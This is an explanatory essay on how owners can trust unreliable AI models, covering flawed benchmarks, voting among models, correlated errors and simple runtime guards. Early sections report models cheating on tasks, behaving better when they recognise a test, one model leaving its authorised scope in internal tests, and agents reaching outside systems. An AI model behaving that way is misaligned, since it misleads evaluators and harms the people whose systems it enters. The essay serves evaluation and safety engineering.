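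SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and the project's own tests check whether it works. OpenAI helped select the problems in 2024, and developers then competed on the score for more than a year. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

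About 82 of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16%, are faulty. A model could lose marks on any of them despite solving it correctly, while a model that remembered the project's original fix from its training data would pass, because the tests accept that fix. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

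Even with a sound answer key, testers have to decide how to count runs where the model cheats. METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. Its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave three figures, depending on how METR counted the runs where the model cheated. METR does not regard them as robust.

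The effect is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30.

| How the testers treat the 20 cheats | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 50% |
| As successes | 70% |
| They leave them out | 62.5% |

The right figure depends on the decision. The owner of the invoice agent should count a cheat as a failure or worse, since an agent that edits the order file to match an invoice has cost the company money and hidden the evidence. Someone estimating how dangerous a model could be might prefer a higher figure, because a model that cheated on a task may have been able to solve it honestly. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, lets readers choose. If the figures differ widely, cheating is common enough that any single score is misleading.

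### Models that recognise a test

The problems above don't depend on models behaving differently in tests than in use, but some models do. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked which were from tests. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real case, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and later ones are unlikely to be worse at this.

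A model's recognition that it is being tested makes the test misleading only if the model then behaves better. Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the system card released with the model (2025). In roughly 13% of the transcripts from one automated safety check, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model's misbehaviour rose moderately in some cases. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions when they mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

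Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it thinks are real, never misbehaves in cases it recognises as tests, and recognises 80% of tests. In 3,000 test cases, the developer would expect 6 failures instead of 30, and would estimate the rate at 0.2%. Running 30,000 cases would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the estimate.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use. This is fairly easy for an invoice agent, because a test invoice can arrive through the same mailbox as real ones and lead to a payment that the bank has agreed to reverse. It is much harder when testing whether a model would sabotage its developer, because the situation is rare in real use and looks contrived. Training a model to stop mentioning that it suspects a test would make the test record look better but remove the clearest sign that the model recognises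 tests.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. An AI agent's authorised scope is the set of systems and actions that its user has permitted. The invoice agent would exceed its scope by logging in to a supplier's server to settle a disputed amount.

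Tests are more reliable surrogates when the result is bad. A model may pass because it recognised the test, or because the test omitted the situations that cause trouble. A model that leaves its scope during a test has shown that it can do so, and if it suspected a test, it may well behave worse in real use. The developer also has a commercial reason to discount bad results, so outsiders can give more credit to a decision to act on one. A failed test can still mislead, for instance if the instructions about scope were ambiguous, but the developer can check the transcript for this, whereas a passed test leaves no failure to examine.

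The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If the tests exaggerated the problem, OpenAI lost some months of sales from one model. If the tests were right and OpenAI had released the model, it would have harmed the people whose systems it entered, and the company might not have been able to reverse the damage.

If OpenAI now trains the model on similar scenarios until it passes, a convincing retest will need scenarios from people who had no part in the training. A good result on a different test cannot replace that retest. For example, Gray Swan's low figure for reward hacking by the later GPT-6.2 Astra does not settle whether that model stays within its authorised scope, because a model could complete its tasks honestly and still enter systems without authorisation.

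## Combining several fallible models

When tests cannot show that one model is reliable enough, its owner can give the same task to several models and act on the majority answer. Engineers call this redundancy, and it is probably the oldest way to make a reliable whole from unreliable parts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, trace the idea to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines, who recommended using two human computers. In 1956 John von Neumann described "majority organs", components whose output matches most of their inputs, and showed that a machine could use them to calculate reliably even if every component sometimes failed.

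Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, but copies of one program all fail on the same inputs. In the late 1970s computer scientists therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification and the system uses the majority's output. The method was expensive, so it stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

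### Three models and a vote

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent has three models each propose a payment, and the agent sends the payment that at least two of them propose. Each model is wrong on 1% of invoices (an illustrative figure, like the others for the invoice agent). If the models err independently, the chance that two or three of them are wrong on the same invoice is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

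or 0.03%. Voting has cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400.

This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the wrong models propose the same wrong payment. If they propose different ones, no payment gets two votes and the agent can pass the invoice to a clerk.

Assuming that the models err independently is optimistic, because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose all errors fall on the hardest tenth of invoices, such as smudged scans and part deliveries, and each model errs on 10% of those. Each model is still wrong on 1% of all invoices. But if errors are independent within the hard tenth, the majority is wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of those invoices, or 0.28% of all invoices, about nine times the earlier figure.

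The result gets worse as the models' errors are concentrated on fewer invoices. In every row below, each model is wrong on 1% of invoices overall.

| Where each model errs | Two given models both wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time on every invoice | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 10% of the time on the hardest tenth | 0.10% | 0.28% |
| 50% of the time on the hardest fiftieth | 0.50% | 1.00% |
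| 80% of the time on the hardest eightieth | 0.80% | 1.12% |

Voting doesn't help in the third row and does harm in the last. If four models in five misread a certain kind of invoice, a vote usually overrules the one that reads it correctly.

### The variance of difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived a general formula for how often two versions of a program fail together. Of all the programmers who might write the program, a share θ(*x*) would write a version that fails on input *x*, and this share is higher for harder inputs. If a project picks two of these programmers at random and they work separately, the chance that both versions fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². The rate at which both fail in use is the average of θ(*x*)² over the inputs the programs receive.

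The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result if errors are independent, and the second is the increase caused by uneven difficulty. In the invoice example where a tenth of the invoices are hard, the mean is 0.01, so the first term is 0.0001. The variance is 0.1 × 0.1² − 0.01² = 0.0009. The sum is 0.001, or 0.10%, as in the table.

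A variance is never negative, so separately written versions fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Their result also means that very reliable versions need not fail independently, because their few failures can all occur on the same inputs.

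One calculation of how much shared failures could matter was based on a hypothetical population of program versions with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. On about 99% of inputs no version failed, and on the hardest inputs one in ten did. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Under the assumed pattern of difficulty, a majority vote needs 17 versions to reach that rate. The pattern was invented because nobody had measured a real one.

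Voting provably helps on average if there are no inputs on which more than half of the versions would fail. When such inputs exist, adding versions can eventually raise the failure rate. In one example, the best number of versions was seven.

### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers all come from one population. A project can instead require its teams to work differently, for example by using different algorithms. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>, and the same reasoning gives

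P(both fail) = (mean of θ<sub>A</sub>) × (mean of θ<sub>B</sub>) + covariance of θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub>

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood reaches the same conclusion about redundant hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (failures of several parts on the same case).

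Two models fail together less often than independent models would only if they tend to err on very different inputs. Suppose model A errs on 10% of one tenth of the owner's invoices, model B errs on 10% of another tenth, and neither errs elsewhere. If the two tenths do not overlap, the models never fail together. If half of A's hard invoices are also hard for B, both fail on 0.05% of invoices, five times the 0.01% expected under independence. The joint failure rate falls below 0.01% only if fewer than one in ten of A's hard invoices are also hard for B.

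Choosing the methods is also difficult. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide the methods among the versions when a system needs only one working version. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can check in practice.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more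 random cases and compared the answers with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

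Some of the shared mistakes show why working separately did not prevent them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them.

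Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They argued that the student programmers in the experiment had followed a casual process, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had found few identical faults.

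Around 1990, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed on an average of 0.07% of cases, lower than any published rate from the UCLA experiments. They also pointed out that counting identical faults does not test independence, since unrelated faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Meanwhile, a NASA study had tested 20 programs from four universities, written under a process close to the one the critics recommended, and had also rejected independence. This seems to settle the narrow question of whether separately written programs fail independently, although all of these experiments used students and small programs.

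Knight and Leveson's data show that redundancy helped, and they had never called it useless. The average single version failed on 0.07% of cases and the average group of three on 0.004%, a rate about 17 times lower. In the NASA study the rate was 30 times lower. If the versions in Knight and Leveson's study had failed independently, however, the groups would have failed on only about 0.0001% of cases. A designer who assumed independence would have expected about one failure in a million cases and got about 40.

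Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important defence against wrong requirements. No one has reported a catastrophic failure due to a software design fault in a system of this kind, but Littlewood and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that diversity helps.

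### Stopping when the versions disagree

One of the critics, Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson had counted a failure whenever most versions were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed and the voter could have detected the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output when it should has also failed. That is true of a flight control computer, but other systems can stop safely. In a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

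The invoice agent could also stop, paying only when all three models agree and sending every other invoice to a clerk. In the example with a hard tenth, it would make a wrong payment on at most 0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.01% of invoices, compared with 0.28% for the majority vote. The clerk would receive about 27 of the 1,000 invoices each day. This is much better than a vote, though the rate of wrong payments is still ten times the owner's limit. The method can't catch a mistake that all three models make, so its value depends on how often that happens.

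### How often language models make the same mistake

Public leaderboards record how hundreds of language models answered the same questions, so researchers can measure how often models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the AI company Hugging Face's leaderboard of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

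When two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company (by about 7 percentage points) or had the same underlying architecture (by about 8 points). Agreement also increased with accuracy. On the Stanford leaderboard, the researchers' estimates imply that two average models from different companies give the same answer on 60% of the questions both get wrong, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. An owner who picks the three best models on the market may therefore get three that tend to make the same mistakes.

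A buyer cannot always tell from the names which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Shared training data probably explains some of the overlap between companies, since most developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of other models. The effect of shared data is hard to isolate because developers disclose little about what they train on.

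The 60% figure is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong, not the chance that both are wrong. The invoice arithmetic assumed that wrong models always agree. If they proposed the same payment only 60% of the time, the majority vote in the example where a tenth of invoices are hard would send a wrong payment on about 0.17% of invoices instead of 0.28%, and the rest of that 0.28% would go to a clerk.

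Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of overlap in a single score:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would choose the same option. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

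They applied the score to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Their data include only multiple-choice questions, and they caution that the results might differ for free-form answers. The models in both studies are also at least a year and a half old.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports on 15 models that answered questions about Colombian law. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but that only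 helps an owner who has another way to tell which one. A different kind of component, such as a simple guard that compares a payment with the company's records, may be able to tell which model is right because it doesn't share the models' training.

Some of the measured overlap in models' errors may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it studied got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. Anyone who measures overlap should have a person check the questions that every model gets wrong.

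### Models that check other models

Developers often use a second model to judge the first one's answers instead of having several models vote. Shared errors weaken this check too, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, which had a key, the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy.

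If the invoice agent's vendor uses one model to pay invoices and another to audit the payments, the auditing model's approval rate is likely to overstate the agent's accuracy. The owner can correct for this by having clerks check a random sample of the approved payments.

Running a single model several times is cheaper still. Littlewood and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in ordinary software, where Tandem computers ran two loosely synchronized copies of one program. The pair tolerated 82% of software failures, because many of them depended on a temporary state that the two machines did not share. Repeated runs could remove a language model's random errors in the same way, but they cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Agreement among the runs would then make the wrong answer look more certain.

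### Asking for a joint failure rate

Multiplying two models' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent. Suppose each of two models has processed 3,000 invoices without an error. By the rule of three, the owner can be 95% confident that each model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A vendor may multiply these bounds to claim that both models fail together on fewer than one in a million invoices. But if both processed the same 3,000 invoices, the results directly support only a joint failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because bounding a pair's joint failure rate takes as many error-free results as bounding a single model's failure rate.

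Bloomfield and Rushby describe a range of positions on how much credit an assurance argument should take for diversity among AI components, starting from none. A reasonable rule is to take as much credit as a measured joint failure rate supports. The owner can measure that rate by running all the models on the same random sample of real invoices and having clerks determine the correct payments.

Suppose that in a month of 30,000 invoices model A is wrong on 300, and model B is wrong on 30 of those 300. The two models are then wrong together on 0.1% of invoices. If B is also wrong on 1% of all invoices, that is ten times the rate expected if their errors were independent. With 30 joint failures, the true rate probably lies between about 0.07% and 0.14%, which is a tolerable margin of error. The owner should also record how many invoices the clerks would have to handle, and in how many of the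 30 cases both models gave the same wrong payment, since the agent would catch the others as disagreements.

Fraud needs a separate test in which people try to fool all the models at once, because fraudsters will look for inputs on which the models fail together.

The owner also has to repeat the measurement whenever a supplier replaces one of the models, even with a more accurate one, because the new model could make fewer errors than the old one but share more of them with the other two.

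## A simple guard around an untrusted model

An owner can pair the model with a component small enough for engineers to understand completely, instead of adding more models that may make the same mistakes. The model does the work, and trust in the result depends on the small component.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast one safely if it runs in a separate part of the computer and works on the list only through a small verified program, which lets it reorder items but not add, change or delete any. When the fast program finishes, the verified program compares each item with the next one. If any pair is out of order, or the fast program doesn't finish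 before a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead.

For a list of a million names, a fast method needs about 20 million comparisons. Sha's slow method, bubble sort, may need 500 billion, while the check needs one million. The output is correct whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would also be true if a person did the sorting.

Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, give another reason to prefer this arrangement to several versions and a vote. Dividing a development budget among versions can raise or lower reliability, and a simple, reliable core that performs the critical functions matters most. For example, suppose a vendor can afford one program that is wrong on 1% of invoices, or three programs with a third of the effort each, which are wrong on 3%. If all the errors fall on the hardest tenth of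 invoices, each of the three is wrong on 30% of those, and a majority vote is wrong on about 2.2% of all invoices, compared with 1% for the single program. A guard of a few hundred lines takes a much smaller share of the budget.

### The Simplex architecture

A program can check whether a list is in order, but usually nobody can say whether one particular movement of an aircraft's rudder is correct. Sha's Simplex architecture checks something easier, which is whether the aircraft would still be in a state from which a simple controller could recover. According to Crenshaw (2008), the 2001 paper describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that it keeps the safety of the second while gaining the features of the first. At each moment the system does the following:

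1. The complex controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. A small decision module calculates the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the system carries out the command, even though nobody knows whether it is the best one.
4. Otherwise the module rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must not cross a boundary. The drone moves at 20 metres a second, the simple controller needs 100 metres to turn it round, and the module decides once a second whether to allow the learned controller's command (all figures are illustrative). At 150 metres from the boundary, another second of flight towards it would leave 130 metres, so the module allows any command. At 115 metres, it would leave only 95, so the module rejects a command to continue and the simple controller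 turns the drone round. Engineers have to verify the turn, the distance calculation and the position readings, but not the learned controller.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the same software for this aircraft but gave it two different controllers. The normal controller is sophisticated and works well over a wide range of conditions. The second is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years by 2008. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the second can handle.

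Sha lists three properties that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part (protection), the simple part must run in time (timeliness), and it must work correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed could happen (fault tolerance). For the invoice agent, protection means the agent has no bank password and cannot edit the guard, the list of approved suppliers or the order file. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that supposedly isolated AI agents had reached outside systems in July, so the owner must also test the isolation.

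### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Mehmood (2021) describes it as monitoring a system's state while it operates to prevent imminent violations of formally stated properties. It suits systems that keep learning in use, because verification before release cannot cover behaviour they have not yet learned.

The complex component can be a person. Since 2014, some of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that can automatically roll the aircraft upright and climb. It continually calculates the path this recovery would take and compares it with a map of the terrain. It takes over from the pilot only when there is almost no room left to recover, and returns control afterwards. Waiting until the last moment keeps it from interfering with deliberate low flying.

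Guidance for aircraft developers allows such arrangements. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that ARP4754, which covers the development of aircraft systems, suggests that a complex channel built to Level C and a monitor built to Level A can together satisfy Level A. The monitor is built to Level A, the strictest level, because it is small enough for engineers to meet that level's requirements in full. Bloomfield and Rushby cite ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 standard for keeping unmanned aircraft with complex functions within safe limits. ASTM revised it in 2021, and the new title covers aircraft systems in general. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning, which is limited to systems that assist people or work alongside them, lists ways to reduce the risk that remains when developers cannot fully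 explain a model. One is to monitor the model's output and have a conventional backup ready to take over.

Engineers have also begun to relax the requirement that the backup be simple. In Black-Box Simplex, which Mehmood describes, the backup controller supplies a sequence of commands that should bring the system to safety after the complex controller's next command. The decision module simulates that sequence. If the simulation ends safely, the module carries out the proposed command and stores the sequence. Otherwise, it carries out the sequence it stored last time. Neither controller has to be proven safe in advance, so both could be neural networks. The safety argument instead depends on the simulation accurately predicting how the aircraft will move.

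*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues) applies the original architecture to robots and vehicles that use deep learning. Runtime assurance still needs a fairly good model. If a drone's controller keeps approaching the boundary, the drone will spend most of its time turning round, and each switch is another chance for the simple part to fail.

### Proofs and other checkable outputs

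The sorting example works because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A checker is a guard that verifies an output against a written specification, and mathematics has some of the best ones. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, readers can rely on it without knowing whether the author was careful or human.

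On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The model's error rate hardly matters for a result with a machine-checked proof, but to believe any other result, a reader has to rely on the model's record or find a mathematician to read the argument.

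A machine-checked proof establishes only the formal statement, which may differ from what the manuscript claims in words. Suppose a formal theorem begins "for every payment that is both above and below $100". No such payment exists, so the checker will accept any conclusion. A person therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions and check that the proof adds no unwanted assumptions. This is much less work than checking a 200-page proof, but it requires someone who understands the subject.

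Leaving something out of a specification has the same effect in ordinary software. If a sorting program were required only to put its output in order, a program that returned an empty list would pass. The verified program in Sha's example prevents this by forbidding deletions. Likewise, a payment program that releases nothing satisfies the rule "release no payment larger than the order", and so does one that pays the same order every day.

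Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of check suitable for plans, schedules, program code and physical designs, because it doesn't matter how an AI system produced a design if a trusted tool can verify it. A model can also help write the specification by translating an informal requirement into formal language and revising it until a verification tool finds no more errors or counterexamples. The resulting specification could still differ from what the person wanted. Goodhart's law applies here, because the easiest way to pass the tool's checks may be to weaken the requirement.

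Checkers also have limits. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that an aerodynamic simulator might fail on an aeroplane with an unusual, lopsided design, and that nobody has a reliable way to analyse strategies for games or real situations in advance.

Most of the work that people give to language models has no complete specification. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a good letter to an angry supplier, but the owner can check that the letter promises no payment and mentions no other customer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar partial check for decisions about people: running the system again with a different race or gender and comparing the results. A lender may be unable to specify the right decision on a loan, but it can specify that changing the applicant's gender must not change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby regard the assurance from such checks as weak, and a lender that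 passes this one could still be making bad loans to everybody.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much reliability an owner can claim for a complex component with a simple guard. The problem arose in the early 1990s with the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had two parts that could each shut down the reactor. One had about 100,000 lines of code and needed to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The other was much simpler and did not depend on software. Nobody could claim that the software had no faults, but the simpler part may have had none.

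Multiplying two failure rates gives the wrong answer when both components find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiplied the failure rate of the complex component by a different kind of quantity, the probability that the simple component has any dangerous flaw at all. In the invoice example there are four possibilities:

| | Guard has no flaw | Guard has a flaw |
|---|---|---|
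| Agent proposes a correct payment | No wrong payment | No wrong payment |
| Agent proposes a wrong payment | Guard blocks it | Assume that the wrong payment goes out |

Money goes astray only in the bottom right cell. The assumption there is pessimistic, because a flawed guard would still block some wrong payments. If the agent's failure rate is *p*<sub>A</sub> and the probability that the guard has a flaw is *p*<sub>B</sub>, then

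P(wrong payment) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

The multiplication is valid because a flaw is a fixed property of the guard. A smudged invoice makes the agent more likely to fail, but it does not change whether the guard's program has a flaw.

Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment on 1 invoice in 1,000, and the owner puts the chance that the guard has a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The bound is then 1 in a million, a tenth of the owner's limit of 1 in 100,000. Showing this directly would take 3 million clean payments, or about eight years, whereas showing that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean proposals, or three days. If the vendor replaces the model, the owner can repeat the three-day test, and the evidence about the guard stays valid as long as the guard doesn't change.

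The 1 in a million figure is an average over guards that might or might not have a flaw. There are 999 chances in 1,000 that the agent's mistakes never get past the guard. Otherwise, on the pessimistic assumption, the company sends about one wrong payment a day. If a thousand companies used the same guard, they would all share any flaw in it, so the bound limits each company's expected losses but not the chance that all of them lose money together.

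The bound also gives some protection against fraud. A persistent fraudster may eventually find a type of invoice that fools the agent every time, which raises *p*<sub>A</sub> to 1 for those invoices. The owner is then relying on the guard alone, and the chance of a loss is at most *p*<sub>B</sub>, or 1 in 1,000.

### What "possibly perfect" demands

Littlewood and Rushby call a guard perfect if it never suffers a critical failure. Because a claim of perfection may be wrong, they describe a guard as only "possibly perfect". A proof that the program meets its specification supports the claim but does not establish it, since the specification may omit something important. The claim also covers the rest of the guard's design, including its sensors and the data it relies on. In the invoice example, a guard with a flawless program is not perfect if its supplier list is out of date.

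The strongest evidence that the guard is perfect would be a very short program, a formal statement of the critical property, a machine-checked proof and extensive testing without a failure. A single failure in the final testing refutes the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say the owner must then replace the guard entirely. The agent is allowed a failure rate, so one mistake only changes the estimate of that rate.

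They consider a flaw probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody has experience assigning such probabilities. They use 1 in 100 in their own example, which would raise the bound for the invoice agent to 1 in 100,000, exactly the owner's limit.

A vendor could hardly justify the more favourable figure just by counting flawless guards. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 comparable guards, all known to be free of flaws, to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its guards are flawed. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how far the operating record of similar earlier systems can support such a claim. The vendor of a payment guard might have dozens of such systems, so most of its confidence would have to come from the proof and the simplicity of the program.

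An owner may also not need a perfect guard. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues stress that the simple product holds only if the guard is simple enough to be possibly perfect. They extend the method to a "quasi-perfect" guard, whose failure rate is so small that it makes no practical difference.

### Doubts that the two estimates share

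If the owner knew the probability that the guard is flawed and the probability that the agent fails, the two events would be independent. But the owner only has estimates, and the same evidence can raise both. If the agent keeps paying for goods that never arrived, the owner may doubt that anyone understood the payment rules, including the person who wrote the guard.

Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate probability, *C*, and assume that if a shared fault exists the system fails on every task:

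P(failure) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a failure probability no lower than 1 in 100,000 for faults common to several channels, and the calculation uses that value for *C*. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, the total is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from the shared doubts.

With the same *C*, the invoice agent's bound rises from 1 in a million to 1.1 in 100,000, just over the owner's limit. A better agent or a better guard would barely help, because the shared doubts now account for ten-elevenths of the total. The formula is very cautious here, since the owner would notice on the first morning if a fault made every payment wrong. A more realistic shared fault would affect only a few payments. For example, someone might add a false bank account to the records that both the agent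 and the guard use.

The owner can therefore gain most by making the two components depend on different things. The guard could take bank details from a list that staff confirm by telephone, and delivery records directly from the warehouse. Littlewood and Rushby think this kind of separation can make the contribution of shared mechanisms small when the guard checks a simple safety property that differs from the complex component's detailed instructions. Even so, the owner's figure for the remaining doubt is a judgement that nobody can check by counting.

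Another method, credited to Littlewood and Povyakalo, does not assume that the two estimates are independent. The owner multiplies the two claimed bounds and adds the doubts about them. Someone who is 95% confident that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 invoices, and 90% confident that the chance of a flaw in the guard is below 1 in 1,000, can be at least 85% confident that the combined rate is below 1 in a million. The method does not limit how high that rate could be within the remaining 15% of doubt.

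### False alarms

A guard can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. On 12 May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. Its designers had chosen a poor indicator of the fault they wanted to detect.

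Suppressing false alarms can disable a guard when it is needed. On 8 February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that should have moved the fuel could not send its commands. A separate computer monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would probably have revealed the problem much earlier with few unnecessary warnings.

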